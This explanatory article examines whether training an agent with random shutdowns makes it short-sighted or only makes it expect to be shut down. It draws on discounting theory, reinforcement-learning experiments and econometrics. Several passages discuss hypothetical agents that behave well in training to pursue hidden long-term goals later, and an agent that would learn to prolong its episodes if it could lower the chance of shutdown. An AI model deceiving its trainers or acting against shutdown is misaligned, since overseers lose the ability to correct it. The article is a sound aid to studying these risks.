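# Can training with random shutdowns make an AI agent short-sighted, or only make it expect to be shut down?

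## What is training with random shutdowns, and why might it make an agent short-sighted?

Termination-hazard training is reinforcement learning in which a practice run has a fixed probability of ending at each step. The agent learns to pursue rewards that come soon, because later ones often never arrive. This appeals to people who worry about AI systems with long-term schemes of their own. But an agent that acts for the near term may still care about the distant future and just doubt that it will get there.

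### The vocabulary

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and reward. In the standard picture, described in *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), an agent interacts with an environment. The agent is whatever makes the choices, such as a program that plays a video game, a robot's controller, or a language model that works through a task by issuing commands. At each step, the agent receives an observation and picks an action. Its policy is the rule it uses to get from observation to action, usually a neural network in current systems. After each action, the environment returns a reward, which is a number that scores what just happened. An episode is one run from a starting point to an end, after which everything resets. A game of chess is a natural episode, and so is a conversation with a chatbot. Murphy notes that the length of such a conversation depends on what both sides do.

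The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step onward, and training looks for a policy that makes the expected return as high as possible. Usually the sum is a weighted one. The developer picks a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, and multiplies a reward that lies k steps ahead by γ to the power k:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 0.9 if it is one step away, about 0.35 at ten steps, and about 0.005 at fifty. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and Murphy calls such an agent completely myopic. "Myopia" is the field's usual word for short-sightedness about time.

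The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ). Researchers call this sum the effective horizon and use it as a rough measure of how far ahead the agent looks. It is about 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and about 100 for γ = 0.99, the example in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Murphy converts the horizon into time: if a controller acts every tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to two seconds. Rewards beyond this horizon still count, and at γ = 0.9 those ten or more steps away carry about a third of the total weight.

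Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when an interaction could go on forever. The discount factor γ can also be read as the probability that the interaction continues at each step, with 1 − γ the probability that it ends. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) takes this reading literally and objects to calling discounted problems infinite, because the process ends at a random moment, after about 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025) traces the idea to work by Derman from 1970.

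### The training loop

Termination-hazard training turns that reading into a fact about the environment. The developer chooses a termination hazard, h, which is the probability at each step that a cutoff ends the episode. The continuation probability is then 1 − h. The developer does not have to discount anything, since the cutoffs do the work. Training runs like this:

1. The agent receives an observation, and its policy picks an action.
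2. The environment returns a reward, which goes into the record of the episode.
3. A random draw decides whether the episode goes on. With h = 0.1 the draw ends it one time in ten, whatever the agent has just done.
4. If the episode goes on, the agent is back at the first step. If it ends, the record closes, and any reward the agent was working towards is missing from it, even if the agent was one step short.
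5. After a batch of episodes, the learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions followed by more collected reward become more likely.

After a shutdown, the agent collects no further rewards, but it receives no penalty for the shutdown itself. The learning algorithm learns only from the rewards the agent collected.

Suppose that the agent can take 1 point now or start a job that gives 5 points twenty steps later, and that the hazard h is 0.1. The chance of avoiding shutdown for twenty steps is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If the agent starts the long job in 1,000 episodes, it finishes about 120 times and collects about 600 points. If it takes the single point in 1,000 episodes, it collects 1,000, so the updates favour the single point. At a hazard of 0.01, the agent finishes the long job about 82% of the time and collects around 4,000 points, so the updates favour the long job. The developer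 can therefore set how far ahead the agent appears to look by changing only the hazard. The average episode lasts 1/h steps, so a hazard of 0.1 gives an average of ten steps, which matches the effective horizon of a discount factor of 0.9.

All of this assumes that the agent can't influence the chance of shutdown. If some action lowered that chance, the agent would collect more reward by taking it, and training would teach it to prolong its episodes.

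### Why a developer might want this

The background worry is that an agent might behave well in training for strategic reasons. Suppose it has acquired a goal its developers never intended, and it understands that they would retrain it if the goal showed. It could do what they want for now and act on its own goal later, when it has more freedom. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on short-sighted agents as a route to safe AI, describes deception as a sacrifice of reward now for reward later. An agent that gives later outcomes no weight would have no reason to make that sacrifice, or to quietly gather money or access that its present task doesn't require.

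The essay gives the example of a button that earns an agent +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. An agent that doesn't press it gives up a point now to avoid a larger loss later. The essay compares this to the marshmallow test, the classic experiment on whether children can wait for a bigger treat. In an agent, waiting is a warning sign because it means the agent trades reward across episodes, and it might make the same kind of trade when deciding whether to deceive.

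Short-sightedness provides less safety than this may suggest. An agent can have a harmful goal that it pursues entirely in the present. Another case in the essay shows that beliefs can also undo the effect of short-sighted values. Suppose pressing the button still earns +1, but the 10-point loss from pressing now falls on the agent at every step after the thousandth, and the agent is unsure which step it is at. If it puts more than a 10% chance on being past step 1,000, the expected loss from pressing exceeds the gain, and it holds back. The agent still cares only about the present step, but its uncertainty about which step that is makes it look far-sighted.

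The risk of shutdown also makes the agent less useful. It discourages the twenty-step job in the example above whether that job is a scheme or work the developer wanted done.

### What the updates respond to, and what the agent cares about

A developer controls the training and hopes for something about the agent. *Open Problems with Myopia* keeps the two apart under the names myopic training and myopic cognition. Training is short-sighted when the updates respond only to the near consequences of an action. Cognition is short-sighted when the trained agent itself gives distant consequences little or no weight in choosing what to do. According to *Open Problems with Myopia*, the training might produce the cognition but does not suffice for it, and nobody yet has a precise account of what myopic cognition is. ("Cares about" can sound too human for a neural network. All it means here is that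 an outcome counts in how the agent selects its actions.)

Many people expect training with random shutdowns to make an agent short-sighted. *non myopia stories*, a forum discussion of how far-sighted agents might arise, reports the argument that a model would have no reason to care about what happens after an episode if it gets no reward for it.

This reasoning leaves out the possibility that training on short-term reward produces a long-term goal. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about the risk that AI systems fake good behaviour, illustrates this with a thought experiment in which developers train a model to collect as many gold coins as it can within ten minutes. The model might learn to want coins only in those ten minutes, or it might learn to want as many coins as possible over all time. Both goals can earn the same reward, because the reward depends only on the coins collected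 in the ten minutes. Training gives the model no reason to want coins next year, but it doesn't penalise the model for wanting them either.

Carlsmith distinguishes two senses of "episode". The intuitive episode is the natural-looking unit that the developer has chosen to call an episode, such as a game or a conversation. The incentivized episode is the span of time whose outcomes training actually pressures the model to optimize. If training starts on 1 January and finishes on 1 July, the incentivized episode cannot exceed six months, since no update reflects anything that happened later, and it may be far shorter. A beyond-episode goal is a goal about outcomes later than the incentivized episode, such as the wish for coins over all time.

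The two kinds of episode can differ in ways a developer would not expect. Suppose an agent each day either takes 1 point for itself or gives 10 points to the next day's agent, and the developer calls each day an episode. If training rewards each action only for that day's points, the agent should learn to take the point. Krueger and colleagues tested this with simple learners. Policy-gradient methods, which directly raise the probability of actions that earned reward, did learn to take it. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, sometimes settled on giving about 90% of the time. Carlsmith's explanation is that an agent that usually gives also tends to start the day with 10 points from the day before, and Q-learning credits those points to giving, so training can reinforce giving across days even though the developer calls each day a separate episode.

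With random shutdowns, the incentivized episode ends gradually. At h = 0.1, about one episode in 200 survives fifty draws, so the training updates occasionally respond to consequences fifty steps away. This pressure weakens with distance and reaches zero only at the maximum length the developer has set. The incentivized episode describes only what the updates respond to, and the agent itself may care about a shorter or much longer period.

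### Two agents

The discount factor has the same double meaning. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) lists two things it can represent when it is part of the problem and not just a mathematical convenience. It can represent the time value of rewards, as with people who prefer to have things now, or uncertainty about a termination that the agent does not control, such as someone shutting down a robot. Both readings lead to the same sum, but a trained agent that prefers earlier rewards would be different from one that expects it might be shut down.

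An agent is value-myopic if its preferences give little weight to distant outcomes. Its preference discount, δ, is the factor by which it multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay, apart from any doubt about receiving it. For a value-myopic agent, δ is well below 1, so the agent still takes the single point even when told that it will certainly survive for a thousand steps.

A hazard-believing agent cares about the distant future almost as much as about the present, so its δ is near 1. It acts for the near term because its believed continuation probability, s, is low. This is the chance that it assigns, or acts as if it assigned, to surviving one more step. The agent values the five points more than the single point, but it takes the single point because it expects that it will probably be shut down before it can collect the five.

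Two tenants have gardens, on leases that the landlord can end in any month. Both grow lettuce, and neither plants an apple tree. The first has no interest in apples that are years away. The second would love an orchard but doesn't expect to be there for the first harvest. A neighbour can't tell this difference by looking at their gardens. If the landlord then gives both of them the house for life, the second tenant will order apple trees while the first keeps growing lettuce.

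In termination-hazard training, the developer can see an agent's rewards and actions but not the reasons for its actions. While the hazard stays fixed, a value-myopic agent and one that merely expects to be shut down can make identical choices and collect identical rewards. The difference matters for safety because the value-myopic agent is short-sighted in every setting, but the other is short-sighted only as long as it expects shutdowns. The question is whether random shutdowns can produce a value-myopic agent at all, and how a developer could tell which kind a trained agent is.

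## Why do the two agents act the same during training?

A constant chance of shutdown lowers the expected value of a distant reward by exactly as much as a constant preference for early rewards does. The agent that expects to be shut down and the agent that cares less about later rewards can therefore rank every option in the same order.

### Cutoffs and discounts give the same sum

Suppose an episode continues with probability γ after each step, so the hazard h is 1 − γ. The agent always collects the first reward, r₀, because the first random draw comes after it. It collects r₁ only if the episode continues after the first draw, and r₂ only if it also continues after the second. The draws are independent, so the chance that the episode is still running k steps from now is γᵏ.

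Now imagine the rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on that the agent would receive if no cutoff ever came. Let Iₖ be 1 if the episode is still running at step k, and 0 if a cutoff has already ended it. With E for "expected value of", the proof takes four lines:

1. Total collected = I₀r₀ + I₁r₁ + I₂r₂ + …
2. Expected total = E[I₀r₀] + E[I₁r₁] + E[I₂r₂] + …
3. Expected total = E[I₀]E[r₀] + E[I₁]E[r₁] + E[I₂]E[r₂] + …
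4. Expected total = E[r₀] + γE[r₁] + γ²E[r₂] + …

Line 1 adds up the rewards that arrive before the cutoff, with no discounting. Line 2 replaces the expected value of the sum with the sum of the expected values, which is valid here because the rewards have a maximum size and the chance of survival shrinks quickly. Line 3 splits each term in two. This step requires the draws to be independent of what the agent does, and the identity can fail where they are not. Line 4 fills in the survival chances, since E[Iₖ] is the probability that the episode is still running at step k. The result is the γ-discounted return of an episode that never ends.

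If each agent earns 1 point at every step and γ = 0.9, both totals come to 10, which is why the average episode length matched the effective horizon.

Dewanto and Gallagher take the identity from Puterman's 1994 textbook on Markov decision processes, the mathematical model of step-by-step choice behind reinforcement learning. The identity holds for every policy and every starting situation. If a developer scored every possible policy under cutoffs and then again under discounting, each policy would get the same score both times, so the best policy would also be the same.

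Many learning algorithms never add up a whole episode, but the identity also holds in the equation they use. They estimate a value, V(x), which is the reward the agent can expect from situation x onward. The Bellman equation ties this value to the value of the next situation, x′. With discounting and no cutoffs, it reads (averaging over the possible next situations):

V(x) = r + γV(x′)

With cutoffs and no discounting, the agent reaches x′ with probability γ. With probability 1 − γ the episode ends, and everything after that is worth zero:

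V(x) = r + γ × V(x′) + (1 − γ) × 0 = r + γV(x′)

The two equations are the same, so they have the same solution. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) shows this by changing the environment. It multiplies the probability of every move by the chance of surviving it, and the missing probability becomes the chance of dying. *Recursive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same method for processes that call copies of themselves, as some computer programs do. Such a process can't stop at once, because it has to exit each nested call first. The paper therefore adds an exit path with no reward, so the number of steps it takes to stop doesn't affect the total reward.

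### Episodes of any length

A version of this holds even if the chance of shutdown varies from step to step. *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (Mandal, Radanović and colleagues, 2023) studies episodes whose length can follow any distribution and is hidden from the learner. The weight on the nth reward is then the probability that an episode lasts at least n steps. If half of all episodes last 5 steps and half last 20, the first five rewards have a weight of 1, the next fifteen have 0.5, and later ones have 0.

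The only change to the Bellman equation is that the next value is multiplied by the next step's weight divided by the current step's weight, instead of by a fixed γ. This ratio is the probability that the episode continues, given that it has lasted this long. If the hazard is constant, the ratio is the same at every step and the equation reduces to the usual one.

Mandal and colleagues prove their result in terms of regret, which is how much less reward a learner gets than the best policy would have. A learner's regret with random episode lengths is no larger than its regret in an endless episode with the matching discount. The reverse also holds for some distribution of lengths, as long as the discount weights never rise with distance into the future. The proof assumes that episodes have a finite average length.

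Their algorithm also illustrates the ambiguity between the two agents. Its planner takes a list of weights as input. When the distribution of episode lengths is unknown, a second routine estimates the survival probabilities from the lengths of past episodes and gives them to the planner as the weights. That version plans from a belief about being cut off. But a programmer could enter the same numbers as a preference for early rewards, and the planner would choose the same actions.

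### One product, many agents

An agent's own calculation can combine a preference and a belief. Take an agent that multiplies the value of a reward by δ for each step of delay, and by s for each step it has to survive. A reward k steps away then counts for δᵏ × sᵏ, or (δs)ᵏ, and an option is worth

U = r₀ + (δs)r₁ + (δs)²r₂ + (δs)³r₃ + …

The preference discount δ and the believed continuation probability s appear only as a product, the effective discount. If two agents have the same effective discount, the same option has the highest U for both. An agent with δ = 1 and s = 0.9 therefore acts like an agent with δ = 0.9 and s = 1. The same is true of an agent with any δ between 0.9 and 1 if s = 0.9/δ, such as δ = 0.95 and s ≈ 0.947.

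Suppose that an agent can take 1 coin now or wait for 2 coins. In each sum below, the second number is the weight the agent gives to a delayed coin and the third is the chance it assigns to surviving the wait:

| Agent | δ | s | 2 coins in 5 steps | 2 coins in 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard-believing | 1 | 0.9 | 2 × 1 × 0.59 = 1.18 | 2 × 1 × 0.35 = 0.70 |
| Value-myopic | 0.9 | 1 | 2 × 0.59 × 1 = 1.18 | 2 × 0.35 × 1 = 0.70 |
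| Some of each | 0.95 | 0.947 | 2 × 0.77 × 0.76 = 1.18 | 2 × 0.60 × 0.58 = 0.70 |

All three agents wait five steps for the 2 coins but take the single coin if the wait is ten steps. Two coins are worth 1.06 at six steps and 0.96 at seven, so all three wait at most six steps. The results come from unrounded figures.

Training at a hazard of 0.1 rewards this behaviour, because 1.18 and 0.70 are also the average numbers of coins an agent collects per episode by waiting.

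A value-myopic agent can earn the most reward here only if it ignores the cutoffs when deciding. Suppose an agent has δ = 0.9 and also believes, correctly, that its chance of surviving each step is 0.9. Its effective discount is then 0.81. Two coins in five steps are worth only 0.70 to it, so it takes the single coin, even though waiting would earn more on average. Training would push this agent to wait longer. It could learn to do so by caring more about later coins, by becoming more confident of surviving, or by some of both, and all of these would earn the same reward.

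The learning algorithm has no information that would favour one of these changes. In a policy-gradient method, the update for each action depends on the observation, the action, the probability the policy gave it, and the reward that followed. These data don't include the reason for the action. If two networks give every action the same probability in every situation, they produce the same episodes equally often and earn the same average reward. The algorithm may still adjust their weights differently, because they compute their choices differently. But the reward doesn't favour either network, so which one training produces must depend on something else, such as the starting weights or how easily the algorithm finds each solution.

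If the algorithm also discounts future reward, its discount factor is multiplied by the probability of surviving each step. With a hazard of 0.1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, training favours an effective discount factor of 0.9 × 0.99, or 0.891. A developer who wants the hazard alone to determine the agent's horizon has to set the algorithm's discount factor to 1.

### When the agent is unsure of the hazard

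So far, s has been a single number, but an agent might be unsure how dangerous its environment is. That uncertainty changes the shape of its discounting, which might seem to offer a way to tell a belief from a preference.

Suppose the hazard is either 0.02 or 0.3 per step, and the agent thinks each equally likely. Its chance of surviving one step is the average of 0.98 and 0.7, which is 0.84, so a reward loses 16% of its expected value over the first step. Its chance of surviving ten steps is about 0.423, and its chance of surviving eleven is about 0.410, so expected value falls by only 3% over the eleventh step. If the hazard is 0.3, the agent has little chance of reaching step ten, so nearly all of the remaining expected value comes from the case in which the hazard is 0.02. The discount per step therefore shrinks with distance.

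Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, worked out a version of this in continuous time. His hazard rate, λ, is a risk per unit of time, and the chance of surviving until time t is e^(−λt). A hazard of 0.1 per step corresponds to a λ of about 0.105. If the agent knows λ, its discounting is exponential, which is the familiar γ to the power t. Now suppose that the agent doesn't know λ, but considers small values more likely than large ones, according to an exponential distribution with mean m. Its chance of surviving until t is the average of e^(−λt) over that belief:

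S(t) = ∫ (1/m) e^(−λ/m) × e^(−λt) dλ, with λ running from 0 to infinity

S(t) = (1/m) ÷ (1/m + t)

S(t) = 1 / (1 + mt)

The last line is a hyperbola, so this is called hyperbolic discounting. With m = 0.1, a reward ten time units away keeps 50% of its value, compared with 37% for an agent that is certain the rate is 0.1. A reward fifty units away keeps 17% of its value, compared with less than 1% for the certain agent.

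Other beliefs give other discount curves. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) starts from a gamma distribution with shape α and rate β, for which the same integral gives (β / (β + t)) to the power α. Sozou's case is the one where α = 1. Fedus and colleagues give an even simpler case in discrete time. If every continuation probability γ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the average of γ to the power t is 1/(1 + t). *Strategically influencing an uncertain future* takes a similar approach to repeated games, where the discount factor is also the probability of another round. It makes this factor random because players who are unsure of that probability can't settle on one discount factor.

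Sozou wanted to explain a pattern in human and animal choices. Fedus and colleagues illustrate it with a stranger who offers $1 million today or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the money today. If the choice is between $1 million in 365 days and $1.1 million in 366, many of the same people would wait the extra day. A hyperbolic discounter can switch like this, but an exponential discounter can't, because each extra day reduces the value by the same fraction whenever it comes. With m = 0.2 per day, a hyperbolic discounter values tomorrow's $1.1 million at about $0.92 million today, so it takes the $1 million. A year out, the extra day reduces the value by only about 0.3%, so it chooses the larger sum. A stranger who has kept the promise for 365 days probably won't break it on the next one.

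Sozou's explanation of hyperbolic discounting does not require impatience. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* assumes that the believed chance of getting a reward falls hyperbolically with delay, and that the reward's value is its size times that chance. The second assumption rules out any dislike of waiting, so an agent with δ = 1 can discount hyperbolically because of its beliefs alone.

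Cavatorta and Groom (2019) distinguish pure time preference from doubt that a promised payment will come. They treat the doubt as an extra discount on top of time preference, and show that it makes the effective discount rate fall as the wait gets longer. They compare this doubt to the risk that a competitor eats an animal's food, or that the animal dies before it can reproduce. If a person's time preference itself were hyperbolic, the discount rate would still fall with longer waits even when everyone agreed that the payment was guaranteed.

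So we can't tell from the shape of the curve why an agent discounts. It may discount by 1/(1 + mt) because it is unsure of the hazard, or because it expects to survive but values later rewards that much less. Fedus and colleagues prove that, as in the exponential case, the two agents assign the same value to every action in every situation under every policy. This holds only for plans evaluated at the start of an episode, because an uncertain agent that survives has reason to revise its estimate of the hazard.

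### Training with one, testing with the other

Fedus and colleagues used this equivalence to prepare agents for danger without exposing them to it during training. They trained agents that discounted hyperbolically in a safe environment, then tested them on undiscounted reward in an environment that could kill them. Termination-hazard training does the reverse, since the developer exposes the agent to the danger during training and hopes it will end up discounting future reward.

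Standard learning algorithms rely on the Bellman equation with a fixed discount factor γ, but hyperbolic discounting has no fixed γ. Fedus and colleagues got around this by having the agent learn many values for each action, one for each of a range of discount factors. A weighted sum of these values approximates the hyperbolically discounted value.

Their first test was Pathworld, a toy environment in which the agent chooses one path. Path i is i² steps long and gives i points at the end, so larger rewards take disproportionately longer to reach. At the start of each test episode, the environment drew a hazard rate from an exponential distribution with mean 0.05. This rate set how likely the agent was to die at each step, and the agent couldn't see it.

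When the agent's discount curve matched the true distribution of hazards, its estimates of each path's value had a mean squared error of 0.002. Agents with a single exponential discount had errors between 0.566 and 2.809. One with γ = 0.975 still picked the best path, but it misjudged the values of the others, so it would choose badly if the best path were closed. For example, a path of 100 steps with 10 points at the end is worth 1.67 points by the formula, but 0.80 with a discount of 0.975 per step.

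The hyperbolic agent's advantage shrank when it assumed the wrong mean hazard. Its error was 0.493 when the assumed mean was twice the true mean, 0.814 when it was half, and 1.281 when it was four times the true mean. In another test, Fedus and colleagues drew the true hazards from a uniform distribution. The hyperbolic agent's error was 0.235, and the error of the exponential agent with γ = 0.975 was slightly higher, at 0.266.

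Fedus and colleagues then tested the method on Atari games by adding it to Rainbow, a strong game-playing agent. The new agent beat the original on 14 of 19 games. But a second version, which learned values for many discount factors and acted on only one, did nearly as well. Fedus and colleagues conclude that the gain came from learning about many horizons at once, not from acting on a hyperbolic discount. The Atari results therefore add little support for hyperbolic discounting. Pathworld supports the equivalence more directly, although it involves only one decision per episode. An agent trained there with nothing but a preference for early rewards made accurate estimates for an environment where the only reason to hurry was the risk of death.

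### The cutoff has to count as an ending

All of this assumes that the learning algorithm treats a shutdown as the end of all reward. Some algorithms don't, and with those, random shutdowns have no discounting effect.

The problem comes from bootstrapping, which means using one estimate to improve another. After each step, a bootstrapping algorithm adjusts its estimate of V(x) towards a target, which is the reward just received plus its current estimate of V(x′), discounted if the developer has set a discount. If the episode has ended, the algorithm needs a rule for whether anything more would have followed.

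*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) argues that the learning target for an episode's last step should depend on why the episode ended. If a walking robot falls over and can't get up, no more reward would have followed, so the target should be the last reward alone. If the simulator stopped only to start a fresh episode, the robot could have kept walking. If the developer wants it to walk indefinitely, the target should then also include the estimated value of continuing, even though the robot never reached the next steps. The paper calls this partial-episode bootstrapping and recommends it for any interruption that isn't part of the task.

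In termination-hazard training, the recommended fix removes the effect the developer wanted, even though a random shutdown looks like such an interruption. Suppose the hazard is 0.1, there is no other discount, and one of ten typical visits to the same situation x ends in shutdown. If the algorithm treats the cutoff as an ending, nine visits give a target of r + V(x′) and one gives a target of r. The average is r + 0.9V(x′), which is the target in the discounted Bellman equation. If the algorithm instead estimates the value beyond the cutoff, all ten visits give r + V(x′), and the factor of 0.9 disappears.

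In the coin example, suppose the developer also sets the algorithm's own discount to 0.99, and the agent can take 1 coin now or 2 coins in ten steps. If the algorithm treats cutoffs as endings, the 2 coins are worth 0.63, so the agent learns to take the single coin. If it bootstraps at the cutoffs, they are worth 1.81, so the agent learns to wait. Both versions have the same hazard and can learn from the same episodes. But the version with bootstrapping looks about a hundred steps ahead, although the developer expected a short-sighted agent.

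Pardo and colleagues demonstrated the difference in a small grid with a 50-point goal in one corner and a 20-point goal in another. Each move cost 1 point, and every episode stopped after three steps. They compared three agents:

- The standard agent treated the time limit as an ending but had no clock. It always headed for the nearest goal, even when it didn't have time to get there.
- An agent that could also see the remaining time headed for the nearest goal when it could reach it, and otherwise stayed put to save the cost of moving.
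- An agent that bootstrapped past the time limit always headed for the 50-point goal, however far away it was.

No training episode lasted longer than three steps, yet the third agent learned to plan further ahead than that, because the value of the distant goal spread back through its estimates, square by square, across separate episodes.

The gap was also large on harder tasks. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop in episodes of at most 200 steps, then tested it for up to a million. Over 40 training runs, the standard method's best result was 7,238 steps. With bootstrapping past the time limit, the robot reached the full million steps 7 times. In another task, the agent pushed a cube to a series of targets. It trained in episodes of 50 steps, enough for about one target, and was tested in episodes of 1,000 steps. Its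 best test episode reached 36 targets with bootstrapping and 21 without.

Some of the falls may reflect poor learning rather than a short horizon. A standard agent without a clock sees the same situation sometimes end and sometimes continue, and Pardo and colleagues show that these conflicting targets make its value estimates inaccurate and its training unstable. The grid is clearer evidence because its best plans are easy to work out by hand.

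The experiments also used fixed time limits, which do not act like a constant hazard. An agent that can see the clock can exploit a fixed limit. Given 300 steps to cover as much distance as possible, the hopping robot learned to throw itself forward at the last moment, when falling had no further consequences. Under a constant hazard, the agent has no such moment to prepare for, because the chance that the next step is cut off is always the same. To an agent without a clock, a fixed limit looks like a random chance of ending, but that chance depends on what the agent does. Its starting position seems to end the episode with probability 1/T if the agent waits there for a whole episode of T steps, but seems perfectly safe if the agent always moves away at once.

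Methods that don't bootstrap avoid this problem. REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, uses only the rewards the agent actually collected, so a cutoff always removes any later rewards. PPO, the widely used method in the robot experiments, relies partly on value estimates, so it may or may not avoid the problem. A developer who implements random shutdowns with a software library's time-limit feature therefore needs to check whether the library bootstraps at the final step. If it does, the training gives the agent no reason to be short-sighted in its values or to act as if it expected a shutdown.

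## Can the agent's choices ever reveal which kind it is?

Under a constant hazard, a developer can learn at most the effective discount, the product of δ and s, from an agent's choices. Even that requires assumptions about what the agent values. Economists have studied this problem for decades because they want to know how patient people are and often have only people's choices as evidence.

### Why choices alone are not enough

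Economists call a quantity identified if unlimited data would leave only one possible value for it. They usually study patience with dynamic discrete choice models, in which a person repeatedly picks from a short list of options. A car owner, for example, decides each year whether to keep an old car or replace it. The model's unknowns are the payoff from each option, the person's beliefs about what each option leads to, and a discount factor, β.

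Rust showed in 1994 that choices alone do not identify the discount factor. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, then worked out exactly how much choices leave undetermined. An agent with a different discount factor can make the same choices if its payoffs also differ. The agent in the coin example waits at most six steps for 2 coins when it could have 1 coin now. It may have an effective discount of 0.9 and value 2 coins twice as much as one, or it may have an effective discount of 0.95 and value 2 coins only 1.4 times as much as one. In the second case, 2 coins are worth 1.03 times as much as one coin now if they are six steps away and 0.98 times as much if they are seven, so the agent still waits at most six steps. A developer knows how much reward the training gave for each coin, but not how much the agent values each coin.

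Collecting more kinds of choices doesn't solve this, because no pattern of choices can rule out any discount factor from 0 up to, but not including, 1. Abbring and Daljord (2020), in *Identifying the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models*, restate Magnac and Thesmar's result that, for each of these discount factors, some set of payoffs reproduces the observed choices exactly. Only one set does so once the payoff of a reference option is fixed. Researchers usually deal with this by assuming a plausible discount factor, such as 0.95.

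Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review this literature and its counterpart in machine learning. With ten situations and two actions, the choices provide only ten numbers, the probability of picking the first action in each situation, but they count 211 unknowns in the payoffs, beliefs and discount factor.

The choice probabilities contain some information about strength of preference. These models assume that people also have passing reasons the economist can't see, so the same person may choose differently in the same situation. Under the standard assumption about those reasons, the logarithm of the ratio between two choice probabilities equals the difference in value between the two options. If an agent waits 73% of the time and takes the coin 27% of the time, waiting is worth about 1 unit more to it. But that unit includes everything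 the agent values about waiting, both now and later, and the choice probabilities don't separate the two.

### News about the future

An exclusion restriction, which is an assumption that something affects future payoffs but not present ones, can help to separate them. Suppose a student deciding whether to buy a textbook hears that its resale price will go up. The news doesn't change today's price or how useful the book is this term, so it should matter only to a student who gives some weight to later money. Economists have used textbook resale prices in this way, as well as the expected quality of future games for a console and regulations that raise a household's future costs.

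Abbring and Daljord turn this intuition into an equation in which the discount factor, β, is the only unknown, but the equation can have more than one solution. Suppose an agent learns that an option will give 1 point more at the next step and 1 point less at the step after that. If the news doesn't change the agent's later choices, it is worth β − β² points to the agent. If the agent's behaviour shows that the news is worth 0.21 points, β could be either 0.3 or 0.7. An impatient agent with β = 0.3 gives the gain a weight of 0.3 and the loss a weight of 0.09, while a patient agent with β = 0.7 gives them weights of 0.7 and 0.49. The difference is 0.21 in both cases.

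In the general model, Abbring and Daljord prove that an exclusion restriction leaves a finite number of candidates if values very close to 1 are ruled out. In some problems, such as deciding when to stop for good, only one candidate remains. More news can also help identify the right candidate. If the agent hears only that the option will pay 1 point more at the next step, the news is worth β, so the response will be 0.3 or 0.7, depending on which candidate is right.

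An exclusion restriction also makes it possible to refute the model. In the example, β − β² is never more than 0.25, so the model can't fit an agent that responds as if the news were worth 0.4 points. But the method still relies on an assumption about how the unseen reasons behind people's choices vary. Abbring and Daljord cite work by Norets and Tang showing that if this variation is almost unrestricted, every discount factor between 0 and 1 fits the data again.

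### The assumption of accurate beliefs

Suppose a developer uses an exclusion restriction to measure an agent's effective discount exactly, and it is 0.9. The developer still has to split it into δ and s. Abbring and Daljord's model assumes rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. If the hazard is 0.1, a developer who makes this assumption sets s = 0.9 and concludes that the agent is patient, with δ = 1. But a value-myopic agent that ignores the cutoffs, with δ = 0.9 and s = 1, would produce the same data.

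The assumption can also fail in the other direction. Suppose the developer removes the cutoffs and the agent's effective discount is still 0.9. The true hazard is now zero, so assuming rational expectations gives s = 1 and δ = 0.9, and the agent appears value-myopic. But it may be a patient agent that has not noticed the change. The same agent could then appear patient before the change and impatient after it, even though its preferences and beliefs stayed the same.

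Rawat and Rust call rational expectations a strong identifying assumption, and people often violate it. An, Hu and Xiao (2018), in *Dynamic Decisions under Subjective Expectations*, cite survey research by Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle, which found that people's estimates of their own risk of death differed substantially from the official statistics. The researchers concluded that these mistaken beliefs led the young to under-save by 30% and retirees to spend down their assets 15% more slowly. A young person who overestimates the risk of dying soon has less reason to save, and would look impatient to an economist who used the official statistics.

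An and colleagues estimate people's beliefs from their choices, without assuming that those beliefs are accurate. They applied their method to data on whether women in the United States took paid work, and found that women in low-income households were too optimistic about their household income rising. But the method requires a known discount factor, so it could help find the coin agent's s only if δ were already known.

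Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which researchers inferred what servers believed about their chances of winning. They could do this because they could safely assume that servers wanted to win. A developer can't safely make a similar assumption about a trained agent, because the agent's goal is part of what is in doubt.

### The same problem in machine learning

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour even when the observer knows the discount factor and the probabilities of moving between situations.

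They study agents that choose somewhat randomly, with better options more likely. Let π(a|x) be the probability that the agent takes action a in situation x, and let λ measure how random its choices are. Now pick any number v(x) for each situation. The following reward produces exactly the observed behaviour:

reward = λ log π(a|x) + v(x) − γ × (average v of the next situation)

Each number v(x) is the value that an agent with this reward would assign to situation x. An observer can choose these numbers freely, so with ten situations there are ten free numbers.

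If v is zero everywhere, the reward depends only on how likely the agent is to take each action. The agent then behaves as if it likes some actions more than others, whatever they lead to. This description fits any behaviour, even that of an agent that patiently works towards a distant goal. It is also close to the description of a habit policy, a learned policy that takes near rewards without representing either a time preference or a chance of being cut off.

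These ambiguities matter when the environment changes. Suppose two agents have an effective discount of 0.9 per step. One wants the 2 coins that arrive after five steps. The other doesn't care about those coins but likes choosing the waiting option, which it values at 1.18. Both turn down 1 coin now but accept 1.5. If the effective discount rises to 1, the agent that wants the later coins values them at 2 and turns down the 1.5, while the other still accepts it.

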